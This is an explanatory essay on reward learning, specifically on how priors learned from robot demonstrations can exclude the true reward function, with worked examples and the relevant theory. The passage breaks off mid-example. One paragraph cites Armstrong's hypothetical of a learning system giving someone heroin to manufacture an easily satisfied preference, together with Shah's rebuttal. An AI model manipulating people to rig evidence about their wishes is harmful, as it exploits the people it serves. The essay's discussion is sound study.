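# When a prior learned from demonstrations excludes the true reward function

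## How is a prior over rewards learned from demonstrations, and what does it mean for it to exclude the true one?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns what people want it to do from their behaviour and their stated preferences. It learns a reward function, a rule that gives a stretch of behaviour a numerical score, with higher scores for behaviour that serves the person better. Engineers can also write reward functions by hand, but they often get them wrong. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) gives the example of a simulated robot that was supposed to slide a block along a table but learned to slide the table instead.

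Researchers mostly infer a person's reward function from two kinds of evidence, demonstrations and preference queries. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, often by steering the robot by remote control. In a preference query, the machine shows the person two behaviours and asks which is better. Robot arms with many joints are hard to steer, so demonstrations come out clumsy. The answer to a preference query carries at most one bit of information, so learning from queries alone takes many of them. A natural approach is therefore to use demonstrations for a rough first guess and queries to refine it. The first guess is a probability distribution over reward functions, called the demonstration-derived prior. Problems arise when this prior excludes the true reward function, the one the person really has.

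### A cup, a laptop and a person

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a seated person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, run simulations in a scene like this, with four things that matter to the task and four distracting objects. Two things are enough here: how far the cup stays from the laptop, and how far it stays from the person. Measured aspects of behaviour like these are called features, and the simplest reward function is a weighted sum of them:

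reward = (laptop weight × laptop clearance) + (person weight × person clearance)

Let the true weights be 1 for the laptop and 2 for the person. A path that stays 3 units from the laptop and 1 unit from the person then scores 3 + 2 = 5. A path with those distances swapped scores 1 + 6 = 7, so it is better.

Now suppose the person steered carefully around the laptop while demonstrating but didn't think about their own distance from the cup. The learner learns a prior that allows any laptop weight but fixes the person weight at 0. As Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, inattention and indifference can look the same in a demonstration. Under that prior, the first path is best whenever the laptop weight is positive. The robot takes it, passes close to the person with hot coffee, and loses 2 units of true reward, which is its regret.

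A real learner would rarely end up with a weight of exactly 0. The example is idealised to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

### Updating on an answer

Under Bayes' rule, a learner should update on new evidence by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. For example, three hypotheses might agree on a laptop weight of 1 but disagree about the person weight. The robot shows two paths with equal laptop clearance, one of which stays 1 unit further from the person, and the person picks that one.

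| Person weight | Probability before | Predicted chance of this answer | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 0.450 | 85.8% |
| 1 | 9% | 73% | 0.066 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 88% | 0.009 | 1.7% |

The probability of the true reward function has risen from 1% to 1.7%, and further answers of the same kind would raise it more. If it had started at 0%, the product would be 0 × 0.88 = 0, and no answer could change that, because the rule only multiplies the existing probability.

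The support of a distribution is roughly the set of hypotheses to which it assigns probability. This is only rough because a smooth distribution gives every single point probability zero, even where its density is high. More precisely, a reward function is in the support if every region around it, however small, has positive probability. Suppose a prior spreads two reward weights uniformly over a disc of radius 1. A disc of radius 0.1 well inside it holds 1% of the probability, and one of radius 0.01 with the same centre holds 0.01%. The probability shrinks with the disc but never reaches zero, so the centre is in the support. In the cup example, a wide region around the true weights (1, 2) has zero probability, so the true reward function is outside the support.

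The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much evidence, on average, data from one distribution give against another. On the question in the table, the true reward predicts the further path 88% of the time, and a person weight of 0 predicts it 50% of the time. When the person picks the further path, the evidence for the true reward is ln(0.88/0.50), or about 0.57 nats (a nat is the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms). When the person slips and picks the nearer path, the evidence is ln(0.12/0.50), or about −1.43 nats. Weighting these by how often they happen gives a KL divergence of 0.33 nats per answer. Every reward in the cup prior's support falls short of the true reward by this same amount on this question, so the answer can't shift probability among them.

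### From demonstrations to a prior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from demonstrations. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir framed it in terms of Bayes' rule because demonstrations rarely point to a single reward function. In their example, an expert repeatedly takes an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expert may want to reach any of the three, and the action alone doesn't settle which. They therefore keep a distribution over reward functions, since a single best guess would hide this uncertainty.

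To use Bayes' rule, they need the probability of each observed action under each candidate reward. They assume it is proportional to the exponential of a constant times the action's long-run value, which is the total reward the expert can expect from taking that action and acting well from then on. They also prove that the policy that is optimal for the average reward function under the resulting distribution minimises the expected loss. In the cup example, the average weight on the person is 0, so a robot using this policy ignores the person.

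DemPref, which Palan and colleagues introduced in 2019 and Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, developed further, uses this kind of inference as the first of two stages. It begins with the weighted sum. Write Φ(ξ) for the list of feature totals along a path ξ, added up over all its time steps, and w for the list of weights. Then

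R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ), with the length of w at most 1.

The designers supply the features, and the robot learns only the weights. Before any demonstration, all weight vectors in the unit ball are equally likely.

Next comes a model of the demonstrator. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a person produces behaviour with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward times a constant, β:

P(ξ | w) ∝ exp(β w · Φ(ξ))

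With β at 0 the person acts at random; with a large β they nearly always find the best path. For the two cup paths, with rewards 5 and 7, a β of 1 makes the better one about 7.4 times as likely. (DemPref doesn't depend on this particular model, as Bıyık and colleagues stress, but it is the one they spell out.) If the demonstrations are independent of each other given the weights, their probabilities multiply, and the exponents add. The prior that comes out of the first stage is

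b₀(w) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · [Φ(ξ₁) + … + Φ(ξₙ)])

In words: add up the features of all the demonstrations, and favour weights that point in the direction of the total.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice from all the paths the person could have shown, so it divides by the sum of exp(β w · Φ) over those paths. DemPref's formula leaves out this sum, which depends on w, and the omission can change which weights the prior favors. Suppose only two paths exist, with laptop clearances of 3 and 5, and the person takes the one at 3. With β at 1, DemPref's formula gives a laptop weight of +1 a score of exp(3), about 20, and a weight of −1 a score of 0.05. It therefore favors the weight that rewards clearance, even though the person chose the path with less of it. With the sum included, the probability of that choice is 12% under +1 and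 88% under −1. Leaving out the sum is understandable, since it often takes too much computation to calculate exactly and most methods approximate it, but the omission can bias the prior away from the true reward even when the demonstrations are good.

### From answers to a posterior

In the second stage the robot shows two paths and the person picks one. The model is again Boltzmann-rational, now with only two options, and it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference in reward counts:

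P(person picks ξ₁ over ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)]))

Here β is a separate constant for answers, which need not be as noisy as demonstrations. With β at 1, a difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%, which is where the predictions in the table came from. After each answer the robot updates:

bᵢ₊₁(w) ∝ P(answer | question, w) × bᵢ(w)

It then picks another question and repeats. The 2020 version stops when the best available question is no longer worth the person's effort to answer. A 2019 variant keeps the demonstration as a third option, and the person ranks all three.

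Learning a prior from demonstrations and then refining it with questions works quite well. Palan and colleagues had 15 people train a physical robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, once with five demonstrations alone and once with a single demonstration followed by 15 questions. Participants judged the robot trained with questions better at the task. The robots trained on demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal, because they had learned too large a weight on avoiding the obstacle. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their model, taking demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking questions first.

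All of this assumes that the first stage identifies roughly the right region. Palan and colleagues say this stage should find "a small region of space in which the true reward function lies". A smaller region reduces the number of questions the robot needs to ask, but makes the consequences worse if the true reward lies outside it.

New work still builds on this scheme. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) packages it as a software library in which the demonstration stage is optional. Merker and colleagues adopted the demonstration-based initialisation in their October 2026 study, but changed it because errors in the teaching carry over into the prior. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry model and the Bayesian updating but applies them to neural networks. *CRED* (2026) uses the same weighted sum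 and the same kind of update, but starts from a uniform prior instead of demonstrations. This avoids any exclusion that demonstrations might cause, but also gives up the initial information they provide.

### When different reward functions count as the same

A prior can exclude the exact weights (1, 2) without doing any harm. Weights of (10, 20) rank every pair of paths the same way, so a robot that maximised either would behave identically. DemPref, taken literally, excludes (1, 2) from the start, because it only allows weights within a ball of radius 1 and (1, 2) has length √5, about 2.24. But the ball does include (1, 2) rescaled to length 1, about (0.45, 0.89), which ranks paths the same way.

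Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function are harmless in this sense. One is multiplying it by a positive constant, and another is potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state a number, its potential, and adds to the reward at each step the potential of the next state (discounted like any future reward) minus the potential of the current one. Along a path, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting state's potential affects the total. If all starting states have the same potential, every path's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of paths stays the same. Skalse and colleagues show that these two changes, plus arbitrary changes to the rewards for transitions that can never happen, are the only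 ones that preserve a person's preferences over all gambles between paths. "The true reward" can therefore refer to the whole family of reward functions that these changes connect.

The scale of the weights still matters, because a Bradley-Terry learner infers it from how noisy the answers are. Weights of (1, 2) predict that the person will favour 1 extra unit of laptop clearance 73% of the time, and weights of (10, 20) predict more than 99.99%. The two rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour but predict different answers. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons can reveal more than noiseless ones, which show only the order. This requires unlimited data and noise of exactly the assumed form, which they doubt holds for real people. Dividing the weights (1, 2) by √5 fits them into DemPref's ball, and multiplying β by √5 keeps every prediction the same. The cup example keeps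 the weights at (1, 2), sets β to 1 and doesn't use the ball.

Whether two rewards are equivalent also depends on the environment. If the person always sits right at the laptop, the two clearances are always equal, and weights of (3, 0) give every path the same score as (1, 2). A prior that fixes the person weight at 0 is harmless until the person moves to the other end of the table. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger version of this for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to: two such rewards can be equivalent under the training environment's dynamics and differ arbitrarily wherever the dynamics change.

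When the person and the laptop are in different places, the cup prior excludes the true reward and every reward equivalent to it. The rewards that count as true have a positive laptop weight and a person weight twice as large. Rescaling can't turn a weight of 0 into a positive one. Shaping can't make up for the missing weight either, because two paths with the same start and end can pass the person at different distances.

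### Three kinds of exclusion

A prior can exclude the true reward in three ways. The robot may behave equally badly in all three, but each needs a different fix.

The cup prior is a case of exact exclusion because the true reward, in all its equivalent forms, lies outside the prior's support. The same happens if the designers never supply person clearance as a feature, since omitting a feature is equivalent to giving it a weight of 0. Applying Bayes' rule to more answers cannot bring the true reward back, so some other method is needed.

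In near exclusion, the true reward has a positive but very small prior probability, say one in a million for person weights close to 2. DemPref's formula tends to produce this, because an exponential can get very close to zero but never reaches it. Bıyık and colleagues set β for demonstrations to 0.02 in most of their experiments, which treats them as very noisy. If the summed features of the demonstrations form a vector of length 100, the prior density at the most favoured weights is exp(4), or about 55, times the density at their exact opposites. If the length is 1,000, the factor is exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Enough answers can in principle overcome any such deficit, but participants in the DemPref study answered 15 questions. With that few answers, a reward that takes thousands to recover may as well have probability zero.

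Exclusion by computation is easier to overlook, since nothing is wrong with the prior as written down. The distributions are too complicated to handle exactly, so programs work with a finite sample of weight vectors. DemPref draws its sample with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which takes small random steps through the space of weights. It always accepts a step to a more probable point, and accepts a step to a less probable point less often the larger the drop in probability. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler moves on a grid, so it never samples rewards between the grid points. With either method, the sample may contain nothing near the true reward.

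The chance that a set of sampled rewards includes none close to the true one depends heavily on the number of features. Suppose a sample is close enough if its weights point within 20 degrees of the true direction. With two features and a uniform prior, one draw in nine is close enough, so 100 independent draws will almost certainly include some. With eight features, as many as Merker and colleagues have in their coffee scene, only about one draw in 12,000 is close enough, and 100 draws will include none 99% of the time. Zhou and Biyik note that the need to draw samples limited earlier work of this kind to small models such as weighted sums.

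If the program fixes its sample at the start and only reweights those candidates as answers arrive, a true reward missing from the sample stays excluded, just as if the prior had given it zero probability. In their user study, Merker and colleagues instead draw a fresh sample after every answer. The candidates can then move towards the true reward as evidence builds up, provided the sampler's random steps can reach it and the underlying prior gave it some probability.

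## How do demonstrations come to rule out what the person wants?

Better sampling helps only if the prior gives the true reward some probability. When the prior rules it out, the cause is often the features the designers chose, what the person paid attention to while demonstrating, or a false assumption about how people's wishes turn into behaviour.

### A feature is missing

The simplest cause is a reward model with no term for something the person cares about. For DemPref's reaching task, the designers supplied three features: the gripper's distance to the goal, its height above the table and its distance to an obstacle. If a participant also cared how fast the arm moved, no choice of weights could express that, so the true reward had probability zero before the participant gave any demonstrations.

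The demonstrations may not reveal that a feature is missing, because other features can stand in for it. When the person in the cup example sits beside the laptop, a laptop weight of 3 has the same effect as both true weights together, so a learner without the person feature still predicts the demonstrations perfectly. Then the person moves to the far end of the table. One path stays 5 units from the laptop and 1 from the person, and another stays 3 from the laptop and 4 from the person. The learned reward scores them 15 and 9, so the robot takes the first path. The true reward scores them 7 and 11, so the robot loses 4 units of true reward. More demonstrations with the person beside the laptop would only have made the learner more certain that the laptop weight was 3.

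A weighted sum can also fail to represent what the person wants even when it uses the right features. Someone may want 2 units of clearance and not care about any more, but a weighted sum that values clearance at all must value the tenth unit as much as the first. Bıyık and colleagues list this as a limitation of DemPref and note that well-designed features can get around it. In this example, a feature like "clearance, up to 2 units" would work, but the designers would have to anticipate the need for it.

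A learner can also fail to use the right feature when it has one. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small mistakes about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99%. A learner that selects models by predictive accuracy would pick the first model, which is badly wrong about what the person wants.

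Designers can have a language model choose the features, but the model can also leave out a relevant one. In one simulation, Merker and colleagues had GPT-5.2 pick the relevant features from a list of eight, and their method checked only those for signs of neglect. The method would not have checked any feature that GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected.

### Neglect that looks like indifference

Suppose the learner does have the person-clearance feature, but the person was concentrating on the laptop. The usual Boltzmann-rational model has a single constant β for how carefully the person acts. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own constant:

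P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + βₖwₖΦₖ(ξ))

Here βᵢ measures how much the person attended to feature i while demonstrating. It appears only multiplied by the weight wᵢ, including in the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A weight of 2 with attention 0 and a weight of 0 with attention 1 both give a product of 0, so they assign the same probability to every path, and no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Partial neglect causes a milder version of the same problem, since a weight of 2 with attention 0.5 gives the same probabilities as a weight of 1 with full attention.

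A learner that uses a single β assumes the person pays equal attention to everything, so it counts neglect as evidence of indifference. For example, suppose two paths differ only in that one stays 1 unit further from the person. If the true weight on distance is 2, the person picks the further path 88% of the time when paying attention and half the time when not. On average, each inattentive choice gives the learner 0.43 nats of evidence for a weight of 0 over the true weight of 2. A demonstration with two or three inattentive choices therefore gives about one nat of evidence against the true weight.

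People neglect features for ordinary reasons. Merker and colleagues mention the mental load of controlling several things at once and the physical difficulty of some movements. Sometimes the layout is to blame. If the obstacles all sit at the edges of the workspace, even a careful teacher has no occasion to show how to avoid them. (Their method looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations and asks the person about those.)

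Ignoring a feature doesn't always make the learned reward worse. In one simulation by Merker and colleagues, the demonstrator ignored the cup's height above the table, and the learned reward still scored well from the start. They suggest that paths chosen for the other three features can happen to do well on height too.

### The wrong theory of behaviour

People depart from the Boltzmann-rational model in many ways besides inattention. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they themselves do. A learner trained on these people's driving will give too little weight to caution if it assumes they drive the way they want to be driven.

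In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a rational agent who cared about the task would do it on day one, and one who didn't care would never do it. Alice puts it off until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on her choices with a model that assumes rational behaviour plus some unknown amount of random noise. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she did the task, the estimate returned to roughly its starting value, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate), never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

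The first model took nine days of observation to return to its initial uncertainty. If the observations had stopped on day six, as a short set of demonstrations easily might, the learner would have started its preference queries nearly certain of something false.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors in a learner's theory of how rewards produce behaviour are harmless. They assume unlimited data, so no mistake can come from a shortage of demonstrations. The person turns their true reward R* into behaviour by some rule g. The learner assumes a different rule f, and settles on a reward R for which f(R) matches the behaviour it observed, g(R*). Skalse and Abate then check whether R and R* have the same optimal behaviour or, by a stricter standard, whether they rank all behaviour the same way.

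By the looser standard, a Boltzmann-rational learner can be wrong about quite a lot and still recover the right optimal behaviour, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. Skalse's 2025 summary of the paper gives the example of someone who usually takes the best action but sometimes picks one at random. An inattentive demonstrator can fail to meet this condition, because they may take worse actions as often as better ones. By the stricter standard, the learner can be wrong only about β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error by either standard.

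The stricter standard applies when preference queries will refine the prior, because a query may compare two paths that are both far from optimal. A reward that ranks the best path first but misorders the rest will mispredict the answers.

None of the usual theories is robust to any error about the discount rate (how much less a person values later reward) or about how actions change the state of the world. Skalse and Abate supposed in 2023 that a small error of this kind would lead to a small error in the reward, but a year later they proved that it need not. Their paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where they rank it in opposite order. However close the assumed discount rate is to the real one, in some cases the distance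 is about 0.5 or more. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards, after setting aside the harmless differences.

Potential shaping explains how this can happen. Suppose the person discounts by a factor of 0.91 per step and the learner assumes 0.90. The learner can add to its reward 0.90 times the potential of each next state, minus the potential of the current one, without changing any of its predictions, so the data can't show whether that term belongs there. Under the person's real discount factor, however, the term acts as a penalty for entering each state, equal to 0.01 times that state's potential. If a state has a potential of 10,000, the penalty for entering it is 100, which can outweigh everything else in the reward.

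Small errors in the observed behaviour can do even more harm. If behaviour varies continuously with reward, as it does under the Boltzmann-rational model, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can make the learned reward almost the opposite of the true one. For example, with β at 1, a person who wants clearance, with a laptop weight of 0.01, chooses an extra unit of it 50.25% of the time. A person who wants to avoid clearance, with a weight of −0.01, still chooses it 49.75% of the time.

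These are worst cases, and the theorems don't establish how often they occur. The discount-rate theorem depends on rewards with very large potentials, which a weighted sum of a few features may be unable to express. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the bad cases. But they point out that this works only if the true reward lies inside the restricted set, so the restriction can itself cause exact exclusion.

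### Options the person never had

Steinhardt and Evans also warned that a learner may credit people with options they don't have, and conclude that they dislike those options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied this systematically in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. Their opening example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging stands out, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet next to it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

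In the cup example, suppose the remote control can only hold the cup 1 or 2 units from the laptop. The person wants to keep the cup away from the laptop, so they choose 2. If the learner knows the real options, this choice has a probability of 73% under a laptop weight of +1 and 27% under a weight of −1, so the demonstration is one nat of evidence for +1. Now suppose the learner believes that the options were 2, 3, 4 and 5. To the learner, the person appears to have chosen the option closest to the laptop. The choice now has a probability of 3% under a weight of +1 and 64% under a weight of −1, so the same demonstration is three nats of evidence for the opposite of what the person wants.

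Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated grids, where an agent had to weigh the penalties for crossing lava and for each extra step against the value of reaching a goal. The simulated person always gave the best available demonstration, and the robot started from a uniform prior that included the true reward. They drew the person's real options and the robot's assumed options at random, with 24 cases for each kind of mistake. They measured regret against what the robot would have achieved if it had known the real options, so regret is negative when a mistake happens to help.

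| Options the robot assumes | Who has the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the person's real options | Both the person and the robot's list | 0.04 |
| All the real options and some extra | Both the person and the robot's list | −0.04 |
| Some of the real options and some extra | Both the person and the robot's list | −0.001 |
| All the real options and some extra | Only the robot's list | 0.228 |
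| Some of the real options and some extra | Only the robot's list | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so in many cases the error didn't change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few cases of very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In those cases, the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list, as in the cup example. This can only happen when the robot both leaves out the bad options the person rejected and adds good ones the person never had.

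Random sets of options aren't very realistic, so Freedman and colleagues also tried a plausible human bias. A "goal" sounds like the place where a task should end, so the simulated person considered only paths that ended there, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered avoiding the lava and never reaching the goal. Regret was 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume the person had too many options rather than too few. This is sensible if the person could have chosen the best option, but it only partly helps if they couldn't. If the learner in the cup example adds the option it had missed and assumes the full range from 1 to 5, the demonstration still provides two nats of evidence in the wrong direction.

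### How small biases add up

One misleading demonstration makes the true reward improbable but still easy to recover. Several can nearly exclude it, because DemPref and most similar methods treat demonstrations as independent given the reward, and so multiply their probabilities. If each of ten demonstrations favors a rival reward over the true one by one nat, together they multiply the true reward's odds by exp(−10), or about 0.000045. Even odds would become about 1 to 22,000. At three nats each, as in the cup example with the wrong options, they would become about 1 to 10 trillion.

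Bıyık and colleagues take the assumption to mean that "the human does not consider their previous demonstrations". That may well be true, but it doesn't make the demonstrations independent, because all ten come from the same person, with the same blind spot, using the same awkward controls at the same table. Random slips tend to cancel out over ten attempts, but a shared bias points the same way every time, so the learner counts it ten times.

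Suppose the learner instead allows for a shared bias, and assigns a 10% probability to the person having ignored their own distance from the cup in every demonstration. If they did, a person weight of 2 predicts the demonstrations exactly as well as a weight of 0. However many demonstrations there are, they can therefore lower the odds of the true weight by a factor of 10 at most.

DemPref's formula adds a bias that grows with every demonstration. The formula leaves out the normalising constant (the sum over possible paths), so the distribution peaks in the direction of the demonstrations' total features, and each further demonstration sharpens that peak. If the formula included the constant and the model of behaviour were correct, the distribution would instead narrow towards the true weights.

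Suppose someone with weights (1, 2) gives flawless demonstrations on a cramped table, where the best paths average 4 units of clearance from the laptop and 2 from the person. The formula then gives the highest prior density to weights in the ratio 2 to 1, the reverse of the true ratio. With β at 1, each demonstration lowers the log density at the true weights by 0.89 nats relative to the peak, which amounts to a factor of about 7,700 after ten demonstrations. The result also depends on where the designers set the zero of each scale. If they record clearance as the amount above 5 units, the same paths have average features of −1 and −3, and the formula favours weights that reward keeping the cup close to both the laptop and the person. Such a shift would cancel out if the formula included the normalising constant.

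Bıyık and colleagues usually set β to 0.02, which slows this down, since 500 demonstrations at that setting have the same effect as ten at a β of 1. But when features add up over long paths, their totals can be large enough to offset the low β. Merker and colleagues keep the constant in their own method and estimate it from a sample of paths.

DemPref's simulations may show the effect of too many demonstrations. On two of three tasks, starting with three demonstrations worked better than starting with one, at least early on. On the third, a simulated reaching task, three worked worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, which concentrate the prior further from the true reward. They may be right, since good demonstrations are harder to produce on that task, but the missing constant could produce the same pattern. The experiment can't separate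 the two explanations because the published prior leaves the constant out in every condition.

In DemPref's user study, robots trained only on demonstrations often failed to reach for the goal because they had learned too large a weight on avoiding the obstacle. Participants had steered the arm with a keyboard, and many struggled. The excess weight did little harm in the training layout. In one of the two test layouts, the obstacle stood closer to the robot, and the penalty for approaching it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. Robots that also learned from questions had this problem much less.

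Palan and colleagues had chosen the numbers of demonstrations and questions so that a simulated person would teach the robot about equally well either way. The gap seen with real people therefore suggests a problem with their demonstrations, whether clumsiness, neglect or too little variety in the layouts. The study doesn't show which of these was responsible. It also doesn't show how improbable the prior had made the true rewards, because nobody knew the participants' true weights. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have fixed the problem.

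### The prior or the update?

In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because almost the whole problem is how to update it. Behaviour isn't evidence about preferences until someone assumes a link between the two. A common assumption is that people know their true reward function and pursue it with some random noise. Armstrong thinks both parts of this assumption are false, and that a system that relies on it will go badly wrong from almost any starting prior.

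Most of the cases above support this. Freedman and colleagues' robots started from a uniform prior that included the true reward, and the update led them away from it. The same is true of the model in the Alice example. The exception is a missing feature, which leaves the true reward outside the prior's support from the start, so even a perfect account of human behaviour can't give it any probability.

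Armstrong proposes a joint prior over what people want and how they act on it. The 10% allowance for neglect is a very small example. The hard part is deciding what goes into a realistic one. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to work out both a person's reward and their way of acting on it from the same behaviour, so some assumptions about human error have to come from outside the data.

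Armstrong also claims that a system with a false link might give someone heroin, since they would then ask for more and so appear to have a preference that is easy to satisfy. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that this requires two separate parts, one that estimates the reward by a fixed rule and a smarter one that learns to exploit the rule. A single system that maximises expected reward under its own prior would have no reason to rig its own evidence. But he agreed that such a system would still learn the wrong preferences and act on them if its model of people were false.

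## What do preferences teach a learner whose prior gives the true reward zero probability?

If the prior gives the true reward zero probability, no number of preference queries will recover it, even if the learner knows exactly how people answer them. The learner still updates on the answers and becomes more confident in whichever remaining reward predicts them best. That reward can be harmless or badly wrong, depending on the questions.

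### Zero stays zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability a reward already has, so a reward that starts at zero stays there after any number of answers. The same is true of a whole region of rewards. Martin and Hong (2018) point out in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* that the posterior can't concentrate on the truth if some region around the truth has zero prior probability.

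The statistician Dennis Lindley thought it unreasonable to rule something out so firmly that no evidence could change one's mind. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), he proposed an extra requirement that Bayesian reasoners give nonzero probability to every possibility that logic doesn't rule out and, for continuous quantities, to every open region. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 urged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

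The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. In Lindley's example, a scientist watching a sequence of zeros and ones is certain that each digit is an independent toss of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist still gives the next digit a 50% chance of being a one. Allowing for a biased coin fixes this. But if the sequence strictly alternates, half the digits are ones, so the scientist's prediction stays near 50% even though the next digit is obvious. Letting each digit depend on the previous one handles alternation, but not a repeating 011. Each of these models gives zero probability to the richer one that comes after it.

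A reward learner's prior can look very cautious and still exclude the true reward. For example, it can spread its probability over every weight from −10 to 10 on the laptop feature, yet exclude anyone who also cares about clearance from people. Adding a feature for that clearance fixes this, but a weighted sum of the two features still excludes anyone who wants clearance only up to a point.

Lindley also gives a reason to use simplified models anyway. If a model has a 99% chance of being right, treating it as certain changes any probability by at most 2 percentage points and can save a lot of calculation. But this bound holds only before the scientist sees the data. If the observations fit the model badly, the error can become serious, so Lindley advises being ready to abandon the model. Bayes' rule won't make a reward learner do this, because under the Bradley-Terry model every reward gives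 every answer a nonzero probability, so the calculation never breaks down.

### The closest reward

If the prior rules out the true reward, the learner's probability goes in the long run to the reward in the support whose predicted answers have the smallest KL divergence from the real answers. This is called the closest reward (statisticians say "pseudo-true"). Each answer multiplies the odds between two rewards by the ratio of its probabilities under those rewards. On average, the logarithm of that ratio equals the difference between the two rewards' divergences. If one reward's divergence is smaller by 0.1 nats per answer, 100 answers will typically multiply its odds against the other by exp(10), or about 22,000.

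*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that when the model excludes the truth, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set of hypotheses that depends on the model, the prior's support and the real distribution of the data. The set can contain more than one hypothesis. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior shrinks to a single point. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theory to models with infinitely many parameters and derives how fast the posterior concentrates.

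Their main theorem needs roughly four things:

- The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For preference queries, this holds if the robot picks each question at random from a fixed mix, but not if it chooses questions in light of earlier answers.
- The closest hypothesis doesn't treat anything that really happens as impossible. The Bradley-Terry model guarantees this.
- The prior gives enough probability to hypotheses that predict almost as well as the closest one.
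- The model isn't too complex, in the sense that a limited number of groups can cover all the hypotheses far from the closest one.

The last condition is the hardest to check, but it is often unnecessary. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows that the third condition is enough if the set of hypotheses is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and has a single closest member. The set of laptop weights from −10 to 10 meets both requirements, as long as some of the questions vary laptop clearance.

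The proof expresses the posterior probability of all the "far" rewards as a fraction. The numerator sums prior times likelihood over the far rewards, and the denominator sums it over all rewards. We then divide both by the likelihood of the closest reward. By the third condition, some of the prior's probability lies on rewards that lose less than, say, 0.001 nats per answer to the closest one, so the denominator shrinks no faster than about exp(−0.001n). The same argument works for any other positive number. Each far reward loses at least some fixed amount per answer, say 0.1 nats, so its term in the numerator shrinks like exp(−0.1n). The fraction therefore goes to zero.

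This leaves a gap, because there are infinitely many far rewards and some might fit the answers so far by luck. The fourth condition closes it by sorting the far rewards into a limited number of groups, chosen so that the average likelihood within each group also shrinks exponentially. The sum over these groups is therefore still tiny. The proof doesn't require the closest reward to be close to the true one.

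### How the questions determine the learned weight

The cup prior again fixes the person weight at 0, and here it allows any laptop weight from −10 to 10. The person answers exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for the true weights (1, 2) with β = 1.

Suppose first that the two paths in every question differ only in laptop clearance, with one staying 1 unit further from the laptop. The person picks the further path 73% of the time. With a laptop weight of v, the probability of this choice is 1 / (1 + exp(−v)), which is 73% when v is 1, so the learner correctly infers a laptop weight of 1.

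Now suppose that in every question, one route is 1 unit further from the person and 1 unit nearer the laptop. The person gains 2 and loses 1 by choosing it, so they again choose it 73% of the time. The learner can't attribute this to distance from the person, so it attributes it to distance from the laptop. Under a laptop weight of v, the person chooses the route nearer the laptop with probability 1 / (1 + exp(v)), which is 73% when v is −1. The learner therefore concludes that the person wants coffee close to the laptop.

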